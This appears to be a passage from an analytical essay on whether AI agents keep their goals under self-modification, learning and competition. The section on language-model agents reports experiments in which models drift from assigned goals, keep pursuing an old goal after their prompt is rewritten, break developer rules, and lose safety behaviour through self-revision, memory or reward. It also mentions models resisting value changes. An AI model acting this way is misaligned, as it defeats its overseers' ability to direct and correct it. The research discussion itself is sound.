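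In the oddest of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maximizer expects hostile agents to attack it later, so it changes its own goal to make itself hate green paperclips and lets everyone see that it does. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which adds to the number of paperclips, as its original goal required.

A series of such changes can be more damaging than any one of them. Suppose the paperclip maximizer forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximizer, and each agrees to give half its weight to the other's goal. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. Under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks from cooperating would outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximizer now hates paperclips, although each change was rational when the agent made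 it.

Gandhi's reasoning protects a goal only against the change the agent is considering. To prevent later changes that are worse by the standard of its original goal, the agent would have to foresee the danger and add a rule against such changes when it first changes its goal. Its allies would then trust it less, because a rule that favours the old goal makes the new one less reliable.

### Rivals and convergence

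According to Miller and colleagues, how much an AGI changes its goal depends on its environment. If it is by far the most powerful agent, it has little reason to change its goal because it need not worry about how others treat it. If it faces a few agents powerful enough to matter, it will probably make some changes to its goal. If it faces many equals in a struggle to survive, it may give up nearly all of its original goal.

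In the last environment, which is "hyper-competitive", many AGIs compete for resources they need to survive, and being slightly less competitive than one's neighbours is fatal. They all have the same technology and don't coordinate to limit the competition. Miller and colleagues imagine a game that pairs each AGI with a random partner every day, in which players can reliably cooperate only by showing that their utility functions commit them to it. Let p be the share of an AGI's utility function that it devotes to influencing others, leaving 1 − p for everything else it wants. A higher p brings in more resources, so an AGI with p at 50% loses to one at 51%, which loses to one at 52%, and p rises towards 100%.

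A paperclip maximizer could accept a change to its goal by its original standard. If it refused, it would die and make no more paperclips, but if it accepted and gave paperclips only a tiny weight, it may still make a great many over a long life. In the story that opens the paper, the AGI ends up giving paperclips only a small weight, yet the resources it spends on them could have given trillions of people long and happy lives.

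If one utility function were best for survival, all the surviving AGIs would have nearly the same one. Miller and colleagues stress that this is only a possibility. Different functions might be best in different places, or the best function might depend on which ones the other AGIs have. For example, if aggressive agents do best against passive ones but ruin each other, the population would settle into a mixture of the two. The AGIs might also agree to cap p, although each would be tempted to cheat. Even in this scenario, deliberate choice explains only part of the convergence, because some of it comes from the deaths of agents that refuse to change.

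Miller and colleagues count these changes against their strong orthogonality thesis, which covers every environment, rather than against goal preservation, because the changes depend on how intelligent the AGI is. A dominant AGI that never has to bargain is enough to satisfy their weak thesis. But each AGI in their examples already has both its intelligence and its original goal before it gives the goal up, so the examples describe a loss of stability under bargaining and competition.

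### Small errors in choosing

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that they always choose perfectly, which no real agent does. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proves that an agent may become arbitrarily bad over time even if the value of each choice is within a small amount ε of the best available.

The cause is discounting. With γ at 0.9, the most an agent can gain from any point onwards is 10. Losing all of that 66 steps from now counts as a loss of 10 × 0.9⁶⁶ today, just under 0.01. An agent with an ε of 0.01 might therefore rewrite itself today into one that gains nothing after those 66 steps. By step t, the expected loss can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.99, the same ε allows total failure only after about 917 steps, so the more heavily an agent discounts the future,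 the sooner this can happen. An agent that made equally small errors but could not rewrite itself would never be more than 0.01 below the best choice.

These results are strictly about how well the agent performs, not what it wants. But Everitt and colleagues point out that every policy is optimal for *some* utility function, such as one that assigns the highest utility to following that policy. An agent that adopts a much worse policy may therefore be behaving exactly as if it had adopted a different goal.

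Tětek and colleagues also consider less dangerous imperfections, in agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong utility functions, beliefs or discount rates. If the utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step and γ is 0.9, the agent loses at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. With an error of 0.01 in its beliefs instead, it loses at most about 1.65. These losses don't grow over time, because the agent still chooses perfectly given its slight errors and so has no reason to make itself worse.

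These figures are all worst cases. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that most imperfect agents would deteriorate like this, whereas the stability claim is about most agents. They also assume that the agent can rewrite itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. They show that making nearly perfect choices does not guarantee that an agent will keep nearly the same goal.

### Trusting a successor

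An agent that wants to keep its goal while becoming more intelligent must approve a version of itself that it cannot fully predict. If it could predict every move the new version would make, it would already be as capable. Researchers who study successor agents are trying to make this approval possible. The Gödel machine, a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that Everitt and colleagues discuss, illustrates the difficulty because it must prove that a rewrite of its code will increase its expected utility before making it.

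Suppose the rewritten machine will also act only on what it can prove. To approve it, the original machine needs some assurance that whatever the new one proves is true. If both use the same formal system, the original needs that assurance about its own system. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The original could require its successor to use a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

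Researchers call agents that can approve successors like themselves "tiling agents". The very slow designs that Yudkowsky cites come from research on these agents. They address the difficulty of how an agent can trust its own reasoning. A benevolent agent faces this difficulty as much as a paperclip maximizer does, so it does not count against the strong form of orthogonality.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, doubts that designers could protect a goal by making part of an AGI unchangeable, because the rest of the system would find ways round that part or persuade someone to change it. He would instead give the system a "metagoal", a goal about how its other goals may change. One version requires each change in the system's goals to be at most c times the size of the last, where c is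 a fixed number less than 1. If the first change has size 1 and c is one half, the later ones are at most ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so the changes never add up to more than 2.

Goertzel expects random disturbances to keep the goals fluctuating slightly around a stable pattern. He says the method could fail if the system spends too little effort on the metagoal, the environment is too chaotic, or a rare event pushes the goals a long way at once. Another version of the metagoal lets the goals keep changing, but only at a moderate pace. This prevents sudden reversals but does not limit how far the goals can drift over time.

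The mathematics, which Goertzel calls semi-formal, also has a gap. He applies a theorem about contractions, which are processes that bring any two starting points closer together. If self-modification were a contraction on goals, a system that began by wanting paperclips and one that began by wanting human welfare would converge on the same pattern of goals. A designer who wants to preserve a particular goal wants the opposite. Making each system's changes smaller also does not bring different systems together, because two systems that never changed their goals would be perfectly stable and stay as far apart as they began.

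### Agents with no settled goal

An agent can preserve its goal only if the goal is definite, and Omohundro doubts that the first advanced AIs will have a definite goal. Their designers may leave the goal implicit in a complicated algorithm, or give them several goals that conflict. A robot that likes both chess and checkers may have no fixed rule for choosing between them. Omohundro expects such systems to make their goals explicit, so that later versions can preserve them, and to remove inconsistencies that waste resources or that others could exploit.

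But the present goal may not determine how to remove an inconsistency. Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Reversing any one of these preferences would make them consistent, but the favourite would be Memphis if the last were reversed, New York if the first were, and Chicago if the middle one were. The original preferences give no reason to choose one result over another. An accident of design or circumstance could settle what the agent wants, and from then on it would have a reason to defend the result. Bostrom adds that an agent may never remove all its inconsistencies, since it loses little by keeping them if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit them.

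Designers may also want an agent's goal to remain open to change. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist correction if its designers had specified its goal wrongly. If the designers meant the agent to revise its utility function as it learned what people value, it would want to stop the learning and keep its original function. One way to avoid this is to give the agent a fixed goal that refers to what people value, so that learning changes its beliefs about those values but not its goal.

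The agent must also foresee what a change will do. Gandhi knows what the pill would do, and the agents in these models are told the effect of every modification. A real machine might install an update to speed up its planning without realising that the update also alters how it weighs outcomes, which would be a strong reason to refuse it.

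## Whether goals survive learning and physical embodiment

An agent can lose a goal that it would never choose to give up. It may learn that the world contains nothing quite like the thing it wanted, or the physical parts that store its goal may change. Goal drift is any change in an agent's goal that the agent did not choose.

### Old goals in a new picture of the world

An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world and state its goal. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function calculates the temperature from the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model of the world may not mention them. It still has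 its rule for scoring outcomes, but the rule requires a description of moving atoms, which the agent no longer produces. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the agent can't plan until it is resolved.

AIXI avoids the problem because its goal concerns only its reward signal, which stays the same whatever theory AIXI believes. De Blanc wants agents with goals about the outside world, so he tries to translate the utility function. For each state in the new model, the agent finds the most similar states in the old one and uses their scores.

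He tests the idea on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four locations. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four locations score 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it discovers the corridor has five locations.

The translation gives each new location a set of probabilities over the old ones. A second map goes from old to new, and a computer search adjusts both maps so that each model approximates the other as closely as possible. Translating a new location into the old model, taking a step there, and translating the result back should give what the new model predicts for the same step. Both models should also predict the same observations. The search minimizes the total mismatch, using a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

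The best maps gave this translation. The last row shows how the same maps would translate a different goal, which is to stand in the second of the four old locations.

| New location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old location | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about half each | 3 | 4 |
| Score if the goal was old location 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score if the goal was old location 2 | 0 | 1 | about 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

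With its original goal, the agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. But the translated predictions are imperfect even in this tiny world. If the agent steps right from the new middle location, it arrives at location 4. The translated prediction gives location 4 a probability of only about 36%, and location 5 about 50%.

The score of 0.5 in the last row comes from the search procedure, not from the old goal. The agent had never valued the middle of a five-location corridor at 0.5, because it didn't know such a place existed.

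Even the original goal can be read in two ways. In the old corridor, the target was both at the right end and three steps from the left end. In the longer corridor these are different places, and an agent that cared about the distance from the left end would stop one step short of the right end. De Blanc thinks this second reading is far-fetched, but the four scores don't rule it out. His program also found several different solutions, and he kept the best from ten runs. He describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and does not deal with an agent that gets new sensors.

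### The obliqueness thesis

Taylor is not convinced that a satisfactory method exists. She rejects both the Diagonality Thesis and strong orthogonality. Under her obliqueness thesis, agents' values tend to change as the agents become more intelligent, but do not all converge. She doubts that agents divide neatly into beliefs, which intelligence improves, and values, which it does not affect.

One of Taylor's arguments is that an agent's goal will vary with its intelligence, because an agent states its goal in terms of its ontology and more intelligent agents adopt more realistic ontologies. Paperclips seem a natural goal for a mind of roughly human intelligence, but a less natural one for a mind that thinks in terms of deeper physics. Taylor aims this mainly at the strong thesis, because carrying an old goal into a new ontology adds a complication beyond the goal itself. She adds that the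 weak thesis might fail too, if some values are incompatible with a realistic ontology. That could rule out goals about souls or phlogiston, but a superintelligence should still be able to recognise a paperclip.

Defenders of orthogonality can reply that the agent will reinterpret its goal faithfully. A better theory has to predict whatever the old one got right, including how bent steel wire behaves, so the agent can find the patterns in its new ontology that correspond to paperclips and keep making them. Similarly, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that everything humans value exists only in high-level models of the world, such as those that contain tables and chairs. Physicists can revise their account of what a chair consists of without changing what anyone wants from a chair. The paper leaves open what would happen to our values if the high-level models changed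 radically.

Taylor answers, in the discussion below her essay, that a fully faithful translation requires the new ontology to agree with the old one and merely add detail. Physics has not developed like that. Someone who learns that the rooms of a house connect differently from how they had supposed has to alter what their floor plan already shows, not just add detail. One could look for the translation that alters the old ontology least, much as de Blanc's program does. But someone must decide how to measure the alteration, and Taylor thinks this is more like a preference than something rationality can settle.

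This is a good point about borderline cases. A paperclip maximizer may have to decide whether a paperclip too small to hold paper still counts, and its decision could depend on an accident of its design. But any reasonable translation of its goal will still require enormous quantities of small bent wires. Whether the agent has "lost" its goal depends on how precisely a critic specifies the goal. Ontology change threatens g if g is one precise utility function, but g looks fairly safe if it means caring about paperclips and leaving no room for people. Goals such as justice or a meaningful life have many more borderline cases, so a new ontology could damage them more.

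Taylor also argues from the limits on real agents' computing power. In the standard theory, a perfectly rational agent keeps its probabilities consistent, updates them correctly on new evidence, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. In a complicated world, this takes more computing power than any real agent has. Agents of low intelligence therefore tend to have rough, inconsistent values, while highly intelligent ones have reason to tidy theirs up. Taylor concludes that the strong thesis is false, because tidy values are hard to combine with low intelligence, and untidy values with high intelligence. She also doubts the weak thesis, because very untidy values would limit how intelligent an agent could be.

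This argument restricts how consistent an agent's wants are, but not what the agent wants. Taylor herself gives the apparent coherence of paperclip maximizers as a reason to reject the Diagonality Thesis.

Taylor also argues that we cannot always tell beliefs and values apart. Suppose an agent must choose a machine before it knows whether its steel is soft or hard. Machine A makes 100 paperclips from soft steel and none from hard, while machine B makes 60 from hard steel and none from soft. An agent that thinks the two kinds equally likely expects 50 paperclips from A and 30 from B, so it chooses A. Another agent thinks soft steel is twice as likely as hard, but cares only half as much about paperclips if the steel is soft. It values A at 33 and B at 20, so it also chooses A. In general, we can shift weight from an agent's values to its beliefs without changing anything it does. Since intelligence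 affects beliefs, she finds it unlikely that values are independent of intelligence. She directs this argument at the strong thesis only and considers it weaker than the one about computing power. The argument has a clear limit, because both agents in the example want more paperclips whichever kind of steel they have, and their values differ only in how much weight they give to one possible world compared with another.

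Taylor's last model is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It runs a market in which a growing number of programs bet on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements can never be settled, and the algorithm's probabilities for these may end up almost anywhere, as long as they are consistent with the rest. Taylor counts this against the Diagonality Thesis, since more thinking does not make every opinion converge. But the algorithm keeps revising those probabilities, and it is hard to know in advance which statements can't be settled. Its opinions therefore don't separate into those that thinking corrects and those it leaves alone. Taylor expects that if programmers added symbols for utility to the algorithm's language, its judgements of utility would shift in the same way. This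 too bears on the strong thesis, because it concerns what tends to change with more thought rather than which agents are possible.

An agent built like this might well have an unstable goal. A designer could instead write a fixed rule for counting paperclips and use logical induction only to estimate the count. The agent would then revise its estimates without changing its goal. Taylor doubts that the goal and the estimates would stay separate in a powerful system. A program that searches through huge numbers of other programs might find one that is a capable agent with different goals, and that agent might take over.

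No one knows how far values would shift. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, which is almost diagonal, though she says it is unclear what question she is answering with that number. One commenter suggested 60 degrees.

### Goals made of matter

Taylor's worry about a takeover from within is part of a wider objection, which starts from the fact that real agents are embedded, meaning they are part of the world they act on. Demski and Garrabrant explain this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, can hold the whole game in his mind, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store an exact model of it, and she is made of the same kind of parts, so events in the world can change her.

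In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to define precisely the commonly asserted failures of AIXI as an embedded agent and to prove that they occur, focusing on one variant of AIXI. A failure of AIXI does not show that every embedded agent would fail in the same way.

Part of the embedded-agency objection is a possibility claim. Emmy has limited mental capacity, so she can't represent or check some goals, such as one that depends on the exact position of every particle in the universe. This is Bostrom's point about memory on a larger scale, and it doesn't rule out simple goals like making paperclips.

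The rest of the objection is about stability. A goal that exists as a pattern in matter can change when the matter does, but this need not happen quickly. If a paperclip maximizer stores its goal in one memory that has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption each day, it has an even chance of keeping the goal for about 1,900 years. If it instead stores three copies that fail independently, and every day repairs any copy that differs from the other two, it loses the goal only if at least two copies fail on the same day. Its chance of keeping the goal is then even for more than 600 million years.

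Backup copies do not help an agent that does not fully understand its own goal. Demski and Garrabrant describe an embedded agent's future self as just another part of its environment. Keeping its goal is therefore much like building a successor that shares it, which is hard if the agent cannot specify that goal exactly. The agent may also have to split a task among subsystems. If a machine that builds houses creates a subsystem whose only goal is to build stairs, the two may end up working against each other.

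A goal can also stay the same while the thing it refers to changes. If an AI's goal is to satisfy people's preferences, and a drug makes people want nothing except more of the drug, the AI could make its job much easier by giving them the drug. Its goal as written would be unchanged, but its designers would hardly say it was still pursuing what they intended.

None of this shows which goals will remain. We have no reason to think damaged memory is more likely to turn "make paperclips" into "help people" than the reverse, and a subsystem that cares only about stairs could take over a benevolent agent as easily as it could take over a paperclip maximizer. A critic who expects embedded agents to end up with good goals, or with any particular goals, has to say which changes are common and which goals they lead to.

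### Language models that depart from their instructions

Theorems about goal preservation apply to idealized agents under specific conditions. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats it as an open question how such requirements hold up when systems built on language models revise themselves many times. Experiments so far are short, and most test something easier to measure than goal preservation.

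A language-model agent usually gets its task from a system prompt, which the developer writes before the work begins. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a portfolio in a simulated stock market. The prompt told the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news articles then pressed it to pursue the other goal, without ordering it to switch. An agent that put 80% of its budget into stocks that suited its assigned goal without this pressure, and 60% with it, had a drift score of 0.2.

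When the prompt merely stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. A firmer prompt, which told the agent that the stated goal was its "one and only goal", removed most of the drift.

In a harder test, the agent pursued profit for a while as a means to its real goal, low emissions, and then had to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although in the hardest runs it was slightly slow to sell the ones it already held.

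Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the record of the profit-seeking phase. When they replaced it with filler of the same length, the agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction was probably not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with meaningless sentences, drift rose with the number of these replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier actions, though most of the correlations behind that conclusion were not statistically significant.

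Newer models resist the pressure but can still inherit drift from other models. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) used a similar simulation to test models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over a run partway through, after GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across all the stock-market tests. In some runs, models named the right goal and invested new money correctly but did not sell the stocks they had inherited.

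The effect also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the prompt told the agent to put insured patients first, but the agent faced pressure to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered in this setting after taking over from GPT-4o mini.

In another test, Menon and colleagues let a model pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote its system prompt so that the goal was low emissions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, which complicates the description of such failures as "drift". If these models tend to continue whatever pattern is in their context, the same tendency could make them abandon an assigned goal in one test and keep an outdated one in another. We can't learn much from either result about what the models want for its own sake.

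A model can drift from a goal given in a prompt without losing a final goal it acquired in training. Arike and colleagues say they tested only goals from prompts, not trained ones, and they mention evidence that language models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values without being told to.

When an agent departs from its prompt, that may even be a sign that its trained values have survived. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a series of 12 programming tasks and a rule that favoured one value over another. Comments in the code argued for breaking the rule. When the rule told GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to export user records without anonymizing them, and the comments appealed to privacy, both models broke it increasingly often. When the rule protected privacy and the comments argued for more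 useful data, they almost never broke it. When the rule favoured efficiency over security, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run by the ninth task.

A plausible explanation is that training had given these models a preference for privacy and security, and the comments gave them a reason to act on it. Grok Code Fast 1 instead gave up privacy for more useful data. The study covers only three pairs of values and uses rather artificial rules, but it shows why we can't determine from a drift score alone whether a model's values have weakened.

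During long tasks, agents often compress the record of their work to save space. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, describes this as a source of goal drift because compression can silently erase information. The survey also discusses a simulated vending-machine business in which every model had some runs that collapsed and rarely recovered, though a collapse doesn't necessarily mean that the agent's goal changed.

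### Agents that rewrite themselves

Experiments on agents that change their own instructions, memory or weights come closer to the stability claim, because they include a revision process. (A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how it responds.)

In the mildest version, a model rewrites its own system prompt. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, ran 54 such experiments with six models. In each, the model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it out in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it was finished. Some runs had no assigned aim, while others asked the model to make itself happier or better. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and stayed there, even in a GPT-4o run that lasted 101 rounds. This is weak evidence that goals are stable, because the experiments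 measured the content of the prompts and not the models' behavior, and because the weights never changed, so the same trained model wrote every version in a run.

An agent's behaviour can get worse even when its model's weights are fixed. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could revise their instructions, memory procedures or tools after user feedback with paired assistants that could not. The underlying models were Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. The self-revising assistants completed more of the later tasks, 47% against 36%, but failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the paired assistants failed none.

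That contrast exaggerates the effect, because the researchers searched for tests that the self-revising agent would fail and its partner would pass. Across all the candidate tests, the self-revising agent failed 32% of the time and its partner 24%. This is still a clear difference, though the researchers were looking for failures in those tests too. The failures look more like bad habits than new goals. For example, one agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive information only on request, when hiding it should have been the default.

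Memory alone can greatly change an agent's behaviour. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. With access to these notes, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. Its weights had not changed, so any final goal that training had put there would remain, and deleting the notes should restore the original behaviour.

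The same researchers tested models that train on tasks they have set themselves, which does change the weights. Safety scores fell for every model trained on data it had generated, and the decline was gradual in two smaller models tracked over 200 training steps. A computer-use agent that had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites stopped doing either after training on tasks it had chosen. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a model losing something it learned in training. But a lower safety score could mean that the model cares less about avoiding harm, has become worse at recognising harm, or never had a final goal of avoiding harm and had only learned to refuse certain requests.

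The rewards for misbehaving also matter. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that models that initially followed their developers' constraints became more likely to break them when violations repeatedly earned high rewards. In groups of agents, violations also spread by imitation. The rewards set the direction of this change, so the same process might strengthen the goal of making paperclips in an environment that rewarded it.

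## Which goals competition between agents favours

A goal can almost disappear from a population without any agent giving it up. If paperclip maximizers copy themselves more slowly than their rivals, their share of the population shrinks every generation, though each of them may want paperclips as much as ever. Some critics of orthogonality expect this to happen to every narrow goal. This is a prevalence claim, in which competition determines which agents remain.

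### Land's argument

Nick Land, whose work inspired the Diagonality Thesis, starts from the instrumental goals that Omohundro described, such as self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources. Land thinks these goals serve no further end. In *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Pollack quotes him as saying that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes", and that nature has never produced a final goal "except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". Hypertrophy means overgrowth, as when a taste for sugar that once helped our ancestors find energy now leads people to eat sweets for pleasure.

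Pollack finds the remark about nature plausible, and adds that love, loyalty and justice may have begun as aids to passing on genes. But the remark doesn't rule out the paperclip maximizer. If a company built a machine to supply its offices with paperclips, and the machine came to want paperclips for their own sake, that goal too would have begun as an instrumental value.

Land also rewrites Yudkowsky's story about Gandhi so that the pill makes Gandhi much more intelligent but may change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. For Land, the practical question is whether those who take the pill would beat those who refuse. Gandhi could also look for a safer way to become more intelligent, but in a race he might not have time.

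*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* develops this into an argument about selection. It denies that a reflective, self-improving intelligence would probably stay bound to some narrow goal it picked up in training. The post accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence does not bring human morality with it. It also does not claim that people would be safe, since the winning agents might not care whether we survive.

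According to this argument, a narrow goal slows an agent's growth. A paperclip maximizer must preserve its concept of a paperclip whenever its picture of the world changes. It must keep paperclips as its final goal even after learning that it wants them only because of an accident in training, and it must reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. An agent that values intelligence for its own sake supposedly avoids these disadvantages, because it already wants to become more capable. It therefore grows faster than the paperclip maximizer, and if the competition goes on long enough, narrow goals become very rare.

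### How much a small advantage matters

Suppose one type of agent multiplies by a factor of 1 + s for every 1 by which its rival multiplies. If R is the ratio of the first type to the second at the start, the ratio after t generations is:

R × (1 + s)^t

If the faster type starts with one agent for every 1,000 of its rivals, the time it needs to equal them in number is ln(1,000)/ln(1 + s).

| Growth advantage per generation | Generations needed to draw level |
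|---|---|
| 10% | about 72 |
| 1% | about 694 |
| 0.1% | about 6,900 |
| One in a million | about 6.9 million |
| None | never |

With a 1% advantage, the two types are equally common after about 694 generations, and after another 694 the faster type outnumbers the slower one 1,000 to 1. If neither type has an advantage, the ratio changes only by chance, however fierce the competition is.

The argument therefore needs estimates of the advantage and the number of generations, and the post gives neither. Programs that copy themselves every hour would get through 694 generations in a month. Machines that spread from star to star, taking a thousand years per step, would need almost 700,000 years for the same number.

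The calculation also assumes that the advantage stays the same as the agent grows. If keeping a goal takes a fixed amount of computing, that amount becomes a smaller share of the agent's total. One unit is 1% of the total for an agent with 100 units, and a millionth for an agent with a million. The disadvantage would be much more serious if the computing required grew in proportion to the agent, so supporters of the argument need to show that this happens with wanting paperclips.

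### Wanting knowledge for the sake of paperclips

The obvious reply is that a paperclip maximizer would study physics and improve its methods whenever this led to more paperclips, as Yudkowsky's paid planners would.

*Paperclips Can't Fight Back*, an essay on LessWrong, takes this further. A heap of paperclips can't respond to a new threat, so a competent maximizer would also fill its territory with flexible minds. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a distant region might not have time to wait for orders, so many of these minds would have to act on their own. The essay predicts that they would even become distinct individuals suited to local conditions. If this is right, a region of space controlled by a paperclip maximizer would contain a great deal of intelligence, and an outside observer might not easily tell it from one controlled by intelligence-seekers.

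*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* anticipates this reply and grants that curiosity need not be a final goal to show up in behaviour. It answers that selection also depends on whether an agent's motives hold up under reflection, new ontologies and surprises. But this is mostly a claim about stability. It gives a reason to think the paperclip maximizer might lose its goal, and no separate reason to think that one which kept its goal would be outcompeted.

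The rejoinder also assumes that valuing intelligence puts an agent at little disadvantage. "Intelligence" is at least as hard to define as "paperclip". An agent that wants more of it for its own sake has to decide whether a larger memory or a faster calculator counts, and to decide again whenever its theory of minds changes. It may also use resources on thinking that gives it no advantage, such as centuries of work on useless theorems. A paperclip maximizer would stop studying when further study no longer led to more paperclips.

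### Patient agents

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a general form of the reply in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*. He borrows Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", which is roughly that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy whatever strategy their rivals use. A utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximizer can gather resources in the same way, and differs only at the end, when it uses them to make happy beings instead of paperclips.

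Competition favours patient agents over impatient ones with the same goal, because agents that delay spending on their goal accumulate more resources. Suppose two paperclip maximizers each start with one unit of resources, and their resources grow by 10% per period. At the end of each period, one turns 1% of its stock into paperclips, while the other makes none. After 100 periods, the first has only about 37% as much as the second (0.99¹⁰⁰). If both then turn everything they have into paperclips, at one per unit, the patient agent makes about 13,800 in total and the impatient one about 5,700. But competition doesn't put a patient paperclip maximizer at a disadvantage against a patient utilitarian.

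The goal still takes up some space, but perhaps very little. Suppose a machine that colonizes other stars carries a million gigabytes of software and records, and the description of a paperclip takes up one megabyte, a billionth of the total. If storing the description slowed the machine's growth by the same proportion, a rival without it would gain only 0.1% on the machine over a million generations.

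If the competition never ended, a patient agent that always put off making paperclips would never make any, and would behave just as if it valued growth for its own sake. Land's claim that means turn into ends would then be roughly true of behaviour, even if the agents all had different goals. But the competition for territory will probably end. The universe is expanding, so even the fastest machines could reach only a limited number of galaxies, and an agent that had settled the last of them could start making paperclips.

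### Agents that burn everything

Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways. His main example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. When it reaches a new galaxy, it might burn all of it to get to the next galaxy 1% faster. A paperclip maximizer would rather keep the galaxy to make paperclips.

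A paperclip maximizer would still copy the locusts when a sacrifice gained more than it used up. If burning one galaxy let it claim three others before its rivals did, it would burn the galaxy and end up two ahead. If burning a galaxy gained only half a galaxy on average, it would keep the galaxy, while the locusts would burn theirs and pull ahead in the race for new territory. The locusts' special advantage is limited to sacrifices that use up more than they gain. Nobody knows how often such sacrifices would speed up colonization, or by how much.

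Locusts are also harder to bargain with. Two agents that want to use galaxies for something would both gain from an agreement to burn fewer of them, so better ways to make and enforce promises could prevent much of the waste. A locust has no reason to agree, because it wants to burn resources. Similarly, a locust that likes building weapons has no reason to agree to limit an arms race.

Carlsmith lists other ways values can affect an agent's chances. An agent may refuse to lie or steal. It may have frail humans to protect, or stop to think about whether its strategy causes suffering. An agent that doesn't mind what its descendants value doesn't need the resources that others use to make sure their descendants share their values. It may also be easier to persuade people of some values than of others.

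Most of these handicaps affect agents with humane goals. A paperclip maximizer has no scruples about lying, no people to protect, and no concern for suffering unless it affects output. Of the handicaps on Carlsmith's list, only the effort of keeping descendants faithful to its goal clearly burdens it too. If two types of agent begin in equal numbers, and one grows 1% more slowly per generation because it looks after human beings, the faster-growing type will outnumber it by 1,000 to 1 after about 694 generations. If competition favours some goals over others, it could therefore eliminate kindness long before it eliminated the goal of making paperclips.

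Bostrom has long thought that selection could have such effects. *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) explores scenarios in which unguided evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organization but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. These scenarios are consistent with the orthogonality thesis he later named, but they conflict with the hope that agents of every kind will do about equally well by copying one another.

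He argued that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which traits make future intelligent beings successful. For example, a government could impose a levy on the faster-growing type in the earlier calculation. If the levy cut that type's growth by 2% per generation, its 1% advantage would become a disadvantage of about 1%, and its numbers relative to its rivals would halve every 68 generations.

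A levy like this works only if someone can identify the faster type and make it pay everywhere. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least when it involves locust-like values, but he finds the necessary control frightening. It could become tyranny or stop people from learning and experimenting. One commenter on his talk thought defenders were about 80% likely to have the advantage in space, and concluded that leaving the locusts alone would lose only about 20% of the future's value.

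Carlsmith also doubts that a world of locusts would be entirely worthless. The locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and consciousness may come with such intelligence. They resemble Land's intelligence-seekers in being intelligent, but the locusts value intelligence only as a means.

### Simple agents

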